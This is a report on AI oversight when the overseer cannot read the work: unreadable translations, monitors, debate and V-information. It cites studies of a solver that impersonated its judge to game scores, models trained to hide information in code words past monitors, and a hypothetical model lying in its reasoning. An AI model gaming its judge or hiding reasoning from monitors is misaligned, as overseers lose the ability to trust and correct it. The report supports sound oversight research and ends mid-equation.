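# Overseeing AI systems that work in a medium the overseer cannot read

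## What an overseer does and what it must be able to read

An overseer is a person or another AI model that examines an AI system's work and can approve, reject or score it. An overseer that chooses between answers or marks them is usually called a judge. The work reaches the overseer in some medium, such as English or Burmese prose, machine code, or the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network. An overseer can fall short because they know less about the subject than the system does, or because they cannot read the medium, in which case knowing the subject helps little.

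Developers depend on overseers both during training and after deployment. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or pick the better of two, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of output more likely. Mistaken ratings shape the model in the same way as correct ones. In his workshop talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike observed that AI systems can do harder tasks as they improve, but the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate stays the same. He expected RLHF to start failing when the systems' tasks become too hard for people to evaluate reliably.

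After training, much of the oversight is done by monitors, which are models that read another model's work and flag problems. A monitor may read only the final answer or action, or it may read the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes this. The monitor guesses an attribute of interest, such as whether a model cheated on a coding test, and its accuracy is the probability that the guess is correct. The paper also defines a baseline monitor that sees only the prompt. Reading the reasoning helps only to the extent that it makes guesses more accurate than the baseline's.

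The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers interpret the output correctly, and then disregard it, override it or stop the system. This duty is not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, it will apply from December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, and from August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

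### One judgement, step by step

An overseer follows the same steps whether she is rating work during training or raising an alarm during use. She receives the work, parses its symbols into claims or instructions she can assess, compares those with what she knows or can check, and issues a score, an approval or a veto.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes human oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It says monitoring succeeds when the right information is available and the overseer detects the relevant cues and interprets them correctly. It does not treat parsing as a separate step. In one of its worked examples, a radiologist checks an AI tool's reading of head scans, which radiologists can already read. When the medium may be unreadable, parsing should be a separate step, because the overseer cannot make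 the comparison until she has parsed the material.

Suppose a county's emergency office uses an AI system to draft safety notices after a river floods part of the county. A reviewer must approve each notice before it goes out. She is reviewing a draft, written in English, about gas water heaters, a subject new to her. According to the draft, residents may relight a heater once the water around it has drained away.

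She doesn't know whether the notice is right that a heater which has stood in flood water is safe to relight when dry, but she understands the claim well enough to check it. She can look it up in the manufacturer's guidance or phone the gas utility, and she would learn from a short call that a technician should inspect the heater first. Checking takes time, and she may still consult a poor source or miss a false sentence because it sounded too ordinary to check. But she can ask somebody about any sentence in the notice.

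Now the system produces the notice in Burmese, for residents who read nothing else, and the reviewer reads no Burmese. She can receive the file, but she cannot tell what it says about heaters, or whether it mentions them at all, so she has no claim to check with the utility. What she learned on the phone about flood-damaged heaters is still correct and relevant, but she cannot use it to review the notice. If the Burmese text had dropped a "not", she would have no way to tell.

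She can still see that the page is not blank, that the office's phone number appears on it, and that the script resembles other Burmese she has seen. She could also veto every notice she cannot read, but that would block sound notices along with dangerous ones and leave the Burmese-speaking residents with no warning. If she approves the notice instead, she is in the same position as the monitor that sees only the prompt. She knows what she asked for, and perhaps how often the system gets such requests right, but not whether it got this one right.

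Her approvals of the English and the Burmese notice look identical from the outside. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising an AI agent on programming tasks, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful the participants thought they had been, behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to seek or weigh further evidence, and effective oversight is finding and dealing with a defect the researchers had planted. A conscientious reviewer could spend an hour checking the Burmese page's layout and phone number against the English. She might feel thorough and leave a record of diligent work, but she would have no chance of catching the missing "not".

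### Notices that nobody in the office could read

A dropped or reversed instruction is a realistic error. In *Beyond General Purpose Machine Translation*, Deng, Mehandru and colleagues (2022) describe a test in which Khoong and colleagues ran emergency-department discharge instructions through Google Translate. Most of the translations were acceptable, but one changed an instruction not to take the kidney medicine until the patient had spoken to a kidney doctor into an instruction, in Chinese, to keep taking it until then. A clinician who reads Chinese would catch the error at a glance, but anyone else would see only fluent-looking text. One of the 20 US clinicians Deng and colleagues interviewed, an obstetric and gynaecological surgeon, used Google Translate only for Spanish, because the surgeon could tell by looking at the Spanish whether it was correct.

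Officials have not always been so careful, even when no AI was involved. Swansea Council in Wales once e-mailed a translator for the Welsh half of a road sign barring heavy goods vehicles. The translator's automatic reply said he was out of the office, and officials mistook it for the translation and put it on the sign, according to Gulf News' *Warning sign in Welsh not meant for drivers*. UCSB Geography's *Lost In Translation* adds that the mistake was noticed only after the sign had gone up near a busy supermarket, where Welsh speakers could read it.

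A worse case followed a typhoon that struck western Alaska in September 2022. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sent residents instructions on applying for aid, supposedly in the Alaska Native languages Yup'ik and Iñupiaq. According to Thiessen (2023), one passage meant *‘Your husband is a polar bear, skinny’*, which became the article's headline. The linguist Gary Holton traced the words to field notes from the Russian Far East in the 1940s. FEMA's contractor had apparently shuffled these words into something that "looked like Yup'ik but made no sense". FEMA said that nobody lost aid because of the errors, and dismissed the contractor.

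Someone who could read neither language could have noticed a problem with the Iñupiaq pamphlet, but not with the Yup'ik pages. The pamphlet used the wrong alphabet, and a FEMA spokesman, Tom Kempton, told High Country News that his first reaction was to ask what this "hieroglyphic stuff" was. The Yup'ik pages looked like Yup'ik but had no meaning. High Country News also reported that agency staff rarely double-check translated documents. That is a failing, but staff who could not read Yup'ik would probably have found nothing wrong with those pages even if they had checked.

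The US National Weather Service now uses language models to translate its forecasts and warnings in near real time, and its *NWS Product Translations* page lists as a benefit that this requires no in-house bilingual staff. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the programme works, includes full automation for offices with no bilingual personnel among its three original aims. The model can translate an urgent warning with no person editing the result. People who read the languages take part at other points. Professional translators and bilingual forecasters train and correct the models, and members of the public can give a translation a low rating on the website, which sends it to a human reviewer. *Weather Safety* (2026), a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the service was translating into five languages and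 that about a quarter of its forecast offices were taking part in December 2025. A forecaster on duty who reads none of the five is in the same position as the county reviewer, except that urgent translations go out without her approval.

### Asking an assistant what it means

The reviewer's natural next step is to ask an AI assistant for an account of the Burmese text in English. This kind of help is part of scalable oversight, the search for methods that let weaker overseers supervise more capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions giving the weaker overseer more computing power, or having capable systems debate each other, and cautions that such methods might not work for superhuman systems. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a 2022 definition of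 the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. This definition concerns skill and leaves open whether the overseer can read what the system produces.

Leike's talk gives the standard argument for why assistants help. Suppose a language model writes an entire code base, far too much for a person to check for subtle bugs. A second model reports that on a particular line, given a particular input, the program may do something its author did not intend. A person who would never have found the bug can check the line and confirm it. Leike's general principle is that evaluating work is easier than producing it, though he allowed for exceptions such as encryption, where scrambling a message is easier than unscrambling it.

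The argument depends on that confirmation step, in which the person finds the line and reads it. The reviewer can do this with the English notice. The assistant flags the sentence about relighting the heater and attaches the manufacturer's guidance, and she compares the two. With the Burmese notice, the assistant might report that the third line tells residents to relight their heaters. She can find that line but cannot check that it says this, and it would have looked the same to her if the assistant had passed the notice as sound.

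She can now read, compare and score the assistant's English account, but her score applies to the Burmese notice only if the assistant understood the notice and reported it honestly. If the same model drafted the notice and explained it, a misunderstanding in the draft could well appear in the explanation too, and the two would agree.

It may still be worth relying on the assistant instead of judging the notice directly. The assistant has a record, which she can add to by testing it on notices that a Burmese speaker has already explained to her, whereas she has no such way to investigate a single page she can't read. But she still has to decide whether to trust the assistant's account, and that gets harder as the work does. Leike proposed building up in levels: people train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate, use it to help evaluate harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and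 continue. He called knowing when to trust the assistant a core open part of the plan. One of his worries was that a system might learn to recognise which tasks were beyond its evaluators, better than they could themselves, and do as it liked on those tasks.

Some monitors already have to judge a model's reasoning from a summary. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI exposes only summaries of the reasoning of its o-series and GPT-5.5 models, and that Anthropic has settings that return the raw chain of thought, a model-written summary or no readable reasoning at all. Reading the raw text would bring a monitor closer to the model's reasoning, but the monitor could still be misled, because what a model writes may not reflect the computation that produced its answer.

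Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". That goes too far if it covers a reviewer who relies on a Burmese-speaking colleague, or on an assistant with a long and tested record, because her approval is then as reliable as their reading. It is a fair description of approval given without any such support. They are mainly concerned with volume, which they expect to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output passes expert understanding. That is a different problem from being unable to read the output, because a free week would let a busy engineer review a readable program but would not help the reviewer with her Burmese notice.

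This is a practical problem in late 2026 because AI now produces so much of the work that people used to write and read themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Even an overseer who does look may be unable to read compiled programs, very dense code or a foreign language. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that a model's reasoning may also be illegible or encoded, or may stay inside the network and never become text.

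## Kinds of overseer limitation, from missing facts to being unable to parse

The county reviewer lacked a fact when she checked the English notice, and she could not parse the Burmese one. Overseers can have other limitations too, and the simplest way to tell them all apart is by what would fix each one.

| What limits the overseer | Example | What would cure it |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The system sends her the notice's title but not its text | The text |
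| Missing facts | She does not know whether a flooded heater is safe once dry | A citation, such as the manufacturer's guidance |
| Too little time or skill | She has ten minutes to check a forty-page calculation of when to turn the gas back on | More time, or an argument in smaller steps |
| Unable to parse | The notice is in Burmese | A key, a dictionary or labelled examples |
| Misreading | A word she thinks she knows means something else | Nothing, until someone notices |
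| Missing concepts | The calculation turns on partial pressure, an idea she has never met | Teaching |

An overseer's limitation can also be identified by supplying one remedy from the right-hand column, changing nothing else, and seeing whether her judgements improve. If she corrects her verdict after reading the manufacturer's guidance, she lacked facts. If the guidance makes no difference but a dictionary helps, she could not parse the text.

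Missing concepts are easy to confuse with missing facts. An overseer who lacks a fact can understand a citation that supplies it, but one who lacks a concept cannot. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, prepared debates on ten scientific and technological developments that few lay people know well, including "mirror life". Most readers know both words but not what they mean together. The study's materials explain that mirror molecules have the same atoms as natural ones in the opposite-handed arrangement, which is enough for a reader who already understands atoms and mirror images. The same reader might need months to understand a proof built on twenty new definitions, each depending on the one before, and a dictionary would not help much because its entries would use other terms she didn't know.

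Misreading differs from the other limitations because the overseer does not notice that she has failed to understand. *Gift* is the German word for poison. An English speaker who sees it on a bottle will take it for the English word. A dictionary would correct her, but she has no reason to check one unless something makes her doubt her reading.

### What debate experiments already distinguish

Some of these distinctions come from experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) names three set-ups. Under information asymmetry, the debaters have a text that the judge needs but cannot see. Under capability asymmetry, the debaters are stronger models than the judge, such as GPT-4-Turbo debaters with a GPT-3.5-Turbo judge. In the symmetric set-up, the debaters and judge are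 the same model and have the same information.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended this to nine tasks. In their "extractive" tasks, the debaters can read an article and the judge sees only the passages they quote, which a tool confirms are genuine. Their "closed" tasks have no article, so any gap between judge and debaters lies in what they know and how well they reason. Kenton and colleagues considered a hidden article too artificial to be the only handicap, and wanted experiments to reflect the advantages they expected superhuman systems to have over people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They also included a condition that gives the judge the article, which amounts to the remedy test for access.

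Later experiments weakened the judge in other ways. Carro and colleagues gave no participant a text the others couldn't see. Their debaters were Claude Opus 4.5, and their judges were weaker models or people with no expertise in the subject. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a judge with no chain of thought and a visible answer of under fifty words, so that it probably could not solve the problems alone. These restrictions limit the judge's time and skill, and an extra rebuttal turn from the debaters partly made up for them.

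The judges in all these experiments could read what the debaters wrote. Kenton and colleagues came closest to varying the medium, by including questions about images. Only one of their four judge models, Gemini Pro 1.5, could process images, so it alone judged those questions. None of the experiments tested whether debate could help a judge that cannot see the image.

Information asymmetry is therefore the established name for the access limit, and capability asymmetry covers facts, time and skill together. This section splits capability into those parts, adds limits in reading and concepts, and sorts the whole list by remedy. This arrangement was made for this report and is not a standard taxonomy.

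### Information that a given reader can use

The usual measure of information, due to Claude Shannon, cannot tell the reviewer from a Burmese speaker. Let $Y$ be the thing an overseer must decide, such as whether a notice is safe to send, and let $X$ be the text in front of her. The entropy $H(Y)$ is her uncertainty about $Y$ before she reads, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after a perfect reader has read the text. The Shannon information is the difference:

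$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X)$$

Shannon information does not depend on who is reading, so a Burmese notice and its exact English translation carry the same Shannon information about whether the notice is safe.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrated the difficulty with encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. With unlimited computing power one could decrypt them, so by Shannon's measure they are highly informative about the opponent's plans, even if nobody can read them. Xu and colleagues replaced the perfect reader with a predictive family, written $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of prediction rules that a given kind of reader is able to use. Each rule $f$ takes in the text and returns a probability for every possible value of $Y$. The uncertainty left for this kind of reader is

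$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[X](Y)$ is the probability that the rule gave to what turned out to be true. The minus logarithm turns it into a penalty, which is zero for a rule that was certain and right, one bit for a rule that said fifty-fifty, and unboundedly large for a rule that was confident and wrong. $\mathbb{E}$ averages the penalty over cases, and "inf" picks the lowest average that any rule in the family can reach. The same calculation without the text gives $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)$, and V-information is the improvement:

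$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

V-information equals Shannon information when the family contains every possible rule. If the family contains only rules that someone who cannot break the cipher could use, the V-information of the encrypted messages is about zero.

The two measures also differ on translation. Under Shannon's measure, processing a text cannot increase the information it carries about something else, a result known as the data processing inequality. Processing can, however, increase V-information. Decrypting a message adds no facts to it but raises its V-information for an ordinary reader, and accurately translating the Burmese notice into English does the same for the reviewer.

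Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, adapted the idea to overseers. They changed it because comparing the probabilities that different language models assign is unreliable, and because people who oversee AI systems usually care about accuracy or the share of problems caught. In their version, a decoder $d$ is any rule that turns what the reader sees into a decision, and a utility function $u$ scores that decision against the truth. The decoder family $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of all decoders available to a given kind of reader, with limited ability and computing power. The reviewer's family contains "reject everything" and "reject any notice that tells people to relight a flooded heater", which she can apply to English text. It has no decoder that depends on what a Burmese sentence means.

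Let $X$ now stand for what the overseer already has, such as the request she sent to the system, and $Z$ for the work under review. The best average scores without and with the work are

$$U^u_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X) = \sup_{d\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[u(Y, d[X])\big], \qquad U^u_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X,Z) = \sup_{d\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[u(Y, d[X,Z])\big]$$

where "sup" picks the highest average score that any decoder in the family can reach. Generalised V-information is the gain from seeing the work:

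$$I^u_{\mathcal{V}}(Z\to Y\mid X) = U^u_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X,Z) - U^u_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

If a right decision scores one and a wrong one zero, generalised V-information is how much seeing $Z$ raises the reader's best achievable accuracy above that of a monitor that sees only the prompt. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a message in French and a family of decoders that understand only English. The message may contain a lot of Shannon information, but its generalised V-information for these decoders is zero.

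### Two foreign words

Suppose a label carries one of two equally likely foreign words, one meaning "safe" and the other "unsafe", and an overseer has to say which meaning the label has.

Before the overseer sees the word, her best prediction is fifty-fifty, with a penalty of one bit. The word settles the question, so it carries one bit of Shannon information no matter who is looking. If she can read the language, she can then predict the correct answer with certainty, and her penalty falls to zero. The V-information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and her accuracy rises from 50% to 100%.

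An overseer to whom all foreign words look alike can only use rules that treat the two words the same way. The best of these rules still gives fifty-fifty odds, with a penalty of one bit, so the V-information is 1 − 1 = 0. She is right half the time, as if she had never seen the label.

Shannon's measure distinguishes an overseer who receives a label she cannot use from one who receives no label. The first receives one bit, even though she gets nothing from it, while the second receives no Shannon information.

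Two more readers show where the measure stops being useful. One can tell the words apart by shape but doesn't know which means "safe". The other has learned both words but swapped their meanings.

| Overseer | Shannon information she receives | V-information | How often she is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never sees the word | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Finds all foreign words alike | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |
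| Can tell the words apart but not which is which | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% |
| Has the two meanings swapped | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% |
| Reads the language | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |

The readers in the last three rows can all tell the words apart, so they have the same family of rules available to them. That family contains the correct rule, and V-information measures how well the best rule in the family does, not the rule a particular reader uses. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) gives a similar example, in which two systems both have one bit of V-information relative to a shared family, but one never errs and the other errs half the time.

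A reader who can tell the words apart but doesn't know their meanings can still learn them. In this tiny language, one labelled outcome is enough, because once she hears that the item with the first word was safe, she knows both words. An overseer to whom all foreign words look alike would still be guessing after a thousand labelled items. A real language takes far more than one example. Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the error in estimating V-information from labelled samples. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. It is looser for richer families, because a reader who can consider more rules can more easily settle on one that fits the examples by accident.

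### Why the formulas still need the remedy test

In the notation of Anwar and colleagues, sending the overseer a missing text supplies $Z$, and a citation adds to $X$. More time, a key to the language and teaching all enlarge $\mathcal{V}$, so one cannot tell from a low score which of these the overseer needs. A reader who knows a proof's language but cannot follow the argument may get zero V-information from the page, and so may a reader who could follow the argument but does not know the language. Giving each a dictionary would distinguish them, because it would help only the second.

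Anwar and colleagues prove with an example that a weak reader can look like one who lacks the key to a code, even when nobody has encoded anything. In their example, a message is a hidden value, either zero or one, plus random noise. A reader who guesses "one" whenever the message exceeds a half is right about 69% of the time. A reader too weak to apply a threshold always guesses "one" and is right 50% of the time. This is a problem for their measure of hidden content, the steganographic gap, because it compares what two readers get from the same message. They suggest trying several readers of different strength. If even very capable readers gain nothing from the message, the reader's weakness becomes a less likely explanation for the gap.

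The remedy test has its own weakness, since one remedy can sometimes substitute for another. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to keep track of coin flips while writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The longer they made other models think about its reasoning, the more often those models worked out the code. Extra time could substitute for a dictionary because the models could check their guesses against the coin problem. The reviewer of the Burmese page has much less to check guesses against.

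Both forms of V-information also assume that a reader can ignore a text when ignoring it is best. This condition, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance, guarantees that neither measure falls below zero. Real readers do not always ignore a text when they should. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a related score for single cases, pointwise V-information, which can be negative when a model would have done better without the input. The overseer with the swapped meanings is an extreme example, since she is always wrong when she reads the label but would be right half the time if she guessed without reading it.

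### Judges with and without the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much missing access impairs an AI judge. They showed the same judge the same piece of work twice, once "blind", with only the output, and once "informed", with both the output and the material it was supposed to respect.

In one case, a user wanted to know what people typically pay to build an extra storey onto a home. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not settle the question. The blind judge, which could not see the passages, found nothing wrong with the reply in three separate runs. When the same judge was shown the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a range of 100 to 300 dollars per square foot. The reply was in plain English, so the judge could parse it without the passages but could not check it.

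The clearest figures come from 1,100 claims in LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark in which people have labelled whether a source document supports each claim. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims a judge flags and the share of supported claims it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Their three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when blind and between 0.775 and 0.795 when informed, so the lowest informed score was almost 0.19 above the highest blind score.

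The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, yet the blind scores differed by at most 0.022. This is roughly what one would expect from an access limit. A more capable reader has a larger decoder family, but that helps little when the deciding evidence is not in the input. General knowledge can make up for some of the missing evidence, which is probably why the blind judges did slightly better than chance. Kumar and colleagues caution that testing three judges does not establish a ceiling on how well a blind judge could do.

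These scores are more reliable than some of the study's other results because they use the benchmark's human labels directly. For those other results, a small language model decided whether a judge's complaint matched a known error, and on one dataset stricter matching removed the informed judge's advantage.

Access helped on all eleven parts of LLM-AggreFact, but not everywhere. When the work was a summary of a long document, supplying the document raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge could not make use of so much text, in which case it was limited by skill rather than access. On translations out of English, showing the judge the English original lowered its score by 7 to 11 points. They attribute this to the judge focusing on whether the translation kept the original's meaning, in a language it read less well than English. They tested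 this with only one family of judges. V-information does not allow for such a loss, because its ideal reader would have ignored the original.

### Degrees and mixtures

Most of these limitations are a matter of degree, and a small, well-chosen part of a document can help an overseer nearly as much as the whole. Kumar and colleagues found that an informed judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it saw only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source, though it raised somewhat more false complaints.

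How much an overseer can parse also varies. Anwar and colleagues took written reasoning on several kinds of problem and encoded a varying share of its words with Rot13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one thirteen places along in the alphabet. As the share rose from none to all, the reader's benefit from the reasoning shrank steadily to nothing. In their coin-flip experiment, they also used a larger code, with two words for heads and two for tails. Seeing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the model that wrote it by 52 percentage points. A model that had learned only two of the four code words gained 37 points, and one that had learned none missed 92% of the benefit.

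How much a reader understands also depends on what she wants to know. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so when Anwar and colleagues did not spell out the numbers first, a model reading ciphered solutions to math problems could still pick out most of the answers. It did much worse at spotting remarks the researchers had planted, in which the writer said it was under evaluation. The county reviewer can likewise confirm the phone number on the Burmese notice but not the warning, so asking whether she can read the notice is too vague.

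Limitations often occur together, so fixing only one can appear to fail. A reviewer with a perfect translation of the heater notice still can't assess its claim without the manufacturer's guidance, and she can't use the guidance until she can read the notice. It makes sense to try remedies in order and keep each one in place, first making sure the work reaches her, then that she can parse it, and only then looking for missing facts, concepts or time.

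### Overseers who know they cannot read

Knowing that she cannot read Burmese is very useful to the reviewer, even though it does not improve her guesses. She can withhold approval, look for a colleague who reads the language, or record that she approved the notice on trust.

The generalised measure can give credit for this if "cannot tell" is a permitted decision. Suppose a right answer about the foreign label scores 1, a wrong one −3 and "cannot tell" 0. The overseer who cannot tell foreign words apart would average −1 by guessing, so she should decline every time. The overseer with the swapped meanings would never think of declining, and would score −3 on every label. The formula again scores a family by its best decoder, so it assumes the overseer knows when to decline.

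In the study by Kumar and colleagues, blind judges flagged much correct text as wrong. On answers that contained no errors, they flagged 73 to 80% of the text, compared with 25 to 57% for informed judges. On news summaries, a blind judge caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80% of the correct ones.

Acting on such complaints can make a response worse. In an instruction-following test, Kumar and colleagues let models revise their responses using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of requirements the responses met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without a report, it rose to 87%. With the reports, the models fixed no more requirements than they did without them, but broke about six times as many.

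An overseer who is misreading gets even less warning, because the text makes sense to her. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write loan summaries containing a simple code, in which "employment" marked English applicants and "job" marked Welsh ones. In their invented data, nationality decided every loan, while the applicant's finances predicted the decision only about 70% of the time. A model trained on the code predicted every decision correctly from the summaries. A model trained on ordinary summaries treated the two words as synonyms and was right 73% of the time, about as often as the finances allowed.

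## Oversight methods that assume the judge can read the content

Most proposed methods for supervising capable AI systems include a step where someone reads the work or something about it. An overseer who cannot parse the work cannot complete that step, however good the rest of the method is. The step comes at a different point in each method, and only some of the original papers discuss it openly.

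In 2020 Paul Christiano, who had helped to develop both human feedback training and debate, posed a problem in which the judge cannot read the content. In it, a language model has become fluent in English and Klingon by learning from a great deal of text in each. Klingon, an invented language from *Star Trek*, stands in for a language with no dictionary. No document pairs a Klingon passage with its English translation, and no person speaks both languages. When a user asks what "qapla" means, one copy of the model answers "great success" and another answers "minor success".

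The model has probably learned enough to settle the matter, because it could not predict Klingon text well without learning something about how the word works. It is hard to train it to give its best explanation, including how unsure it is, when nobody can tell a good explanation from a bad one. The overseer can read both answers, since they are in English, but she cannot tell which is better, like the county reviewer with two conflicting English accounts of the same Burmese notice.

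### Choosing between two outputs

For reinforcement learning from human feedback, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) assumes "a human overseer who can express preferences" between segments of behaviour, where a segment is a series of observations and actions. The overseer watches each segment as a short video clip. The paper also assumes, without stating it, that her preferences rest on understanding what she saw.

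Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) compare debate with training on human preferences in *AI safety via debate*. They write that a model trained on preferences can solve tasks that the person giving feedback cannot, but she must be able to judge whether the solution is good. Their example is a robot doing a backflip. She can recognise a backflip on a screen even if she cannot interpret the commands to the robot's joints. Human feedback can therefore work in an unreadable medium if the result also appears in a readable one, but a video cannot show the meaning of a word like "qapla".

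Training turns many comparisons into a score for each output. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the scores of two explanations, and $q$ the share of comparisons in which judges prefer A. In the model that developers usually fit,

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If judges prefer A three times out of four, the gap between the scores is ln 3, or about 1.1. Judges who know no Klingon have no good reason to prefer either explanation of "qapla". If they pick at random, $q$ is one half, the gap is zero, and training doesn't push the model toward either explanation. Real judges would more likely pick whichever explanation sounded clearer or more confident, and the model would learn to sound that way.

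Judges could also decline to choose. In *Human-guided Robot Behavior Learning* (2020), a later version of the method lets a person mark two clips as incomparable, which keeps the pair out of the training data. This works if such pairs are rare. Honest judges of Klingon explanations would mark nearly every pair as incomparable, leaving almost no training data.

A developer can also replace the person with another model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model scores the outputs. A well-known version is Constitutional AI, introduced by Bai and colleagues in 2022, in which people write a list of principles and a model compares outputs against them. The method assumes that the model can read the outputs, which is a safe assumption when they are in English. If the outputs were in Klingon, a model fluent in it could still score them, but developers who can't read Klingon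 could not check whether it had applied the principles. The judge might well also be another copy of the model whose honesty is in doubt.

An AI judge may be easy to fool even if it can read every word. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* includes a training run without debate, in which a Gemini 2.5 Flash model solved maths problems and a weaker Gemini model scored its solutions. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained them when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Its scores rose while the share of correct answers fell. A person who read the solutions would have noticed the fake comments, but if the solutions had been in a language she couldn't read, she would have seen only the rising scores.

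### Marking or monitoring the reasoning

Step-by-step supervision, also called process supervision, scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. Lightman and colleagues (2023), for instance, had people mark each step of model-written maths solutions as right, wrong or neutral. A single step is easier to check than a whole solution, so the method helps less skilled judges. But it requires more reading than scoring the final answer, and a judge who cannot read one step probably cannot read the others.

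Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this kind of training could help people supervise tasks whose answers are hard to evaluate, but might also make the written reasoning a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer. With "qapla" there may be little reasoning to grade, because fluent speakers learn a word by meeting it many times and usually cannot say which sentences taught it to them. A model could write out a derivation for the judge, but the steps would cite Klingon sentences, which the judge cannot read.

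Korbak and colleagues focus mainly on monitoring models by reading their chain of thought. They explicitly assume that the overseer can read it, and they argue that a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from lower layers to higher ones as the network works out each word. It can get back to the lower layers only through the words the model has already written.

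That much follows from the architecture, but the architecture does not ensure that people can understand the text. For that, Korbak and colleagues rely on the tendency of models trained on human writing to keep using words as people do. They acknowledge that a model could instead give words meanings that nobody else can decode, which would defeat most attempts at monitoring.

Monitoring might still help more with the "qapla" dispute than any kind of scoring. Suppose a model wrote in its reasoning that the word means a minor success, but that users prefer good news. A monitor that knew English but no Klingon would catch the lie. It would miss the lie if the model reasoned in Klingon, or chose between the two meanings without writing any reasoning.

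### Splitting a hard judgement into easier ones

Other proposals accept that the judge cannot assess the work as a whole and give her pieces she can assess. The simplest adds a critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. As with the bug report in Leike's talk, the method tacitly assumes that people can read the passage the critic points to.

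Christiano and colleagues proposed amplification in 2018. As Irving and colleagues describe it, a person who cannot answer a question breaks it into subquestions, the model answers those, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train the model on the combined answer so that it can help with harder questions. The stated assumption is that a person can split a question and rebuild its answer from the parts even if she could not have answered it alone. She must also understand the question and the parts, which is an unstated assumption of the proposal.

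Leike's talk described recursive reward modelling, also from 2018, which builds up through levels of trained assistants. It explicitly relies on his principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. At the higher levels, people need to understand only the assistants' reports, but someone or something still has to check that the reports match the work.

In debate, two opposing models split up the question by taking turns making short statements to the judge. In one example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the judge can assess correctly, so she never has to consider everything that bears on the choice. The proposal depends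 on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which an efficient algorithm $H$ stands in for the human judge. Given a question $q$, Alice chooses a statement $x$ to make $H$ answer yes, and Bob chooses a reply $y$ to make it answer no. If both play perfectly, Alice wins when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\;\; H(q,x,y) = 1$$

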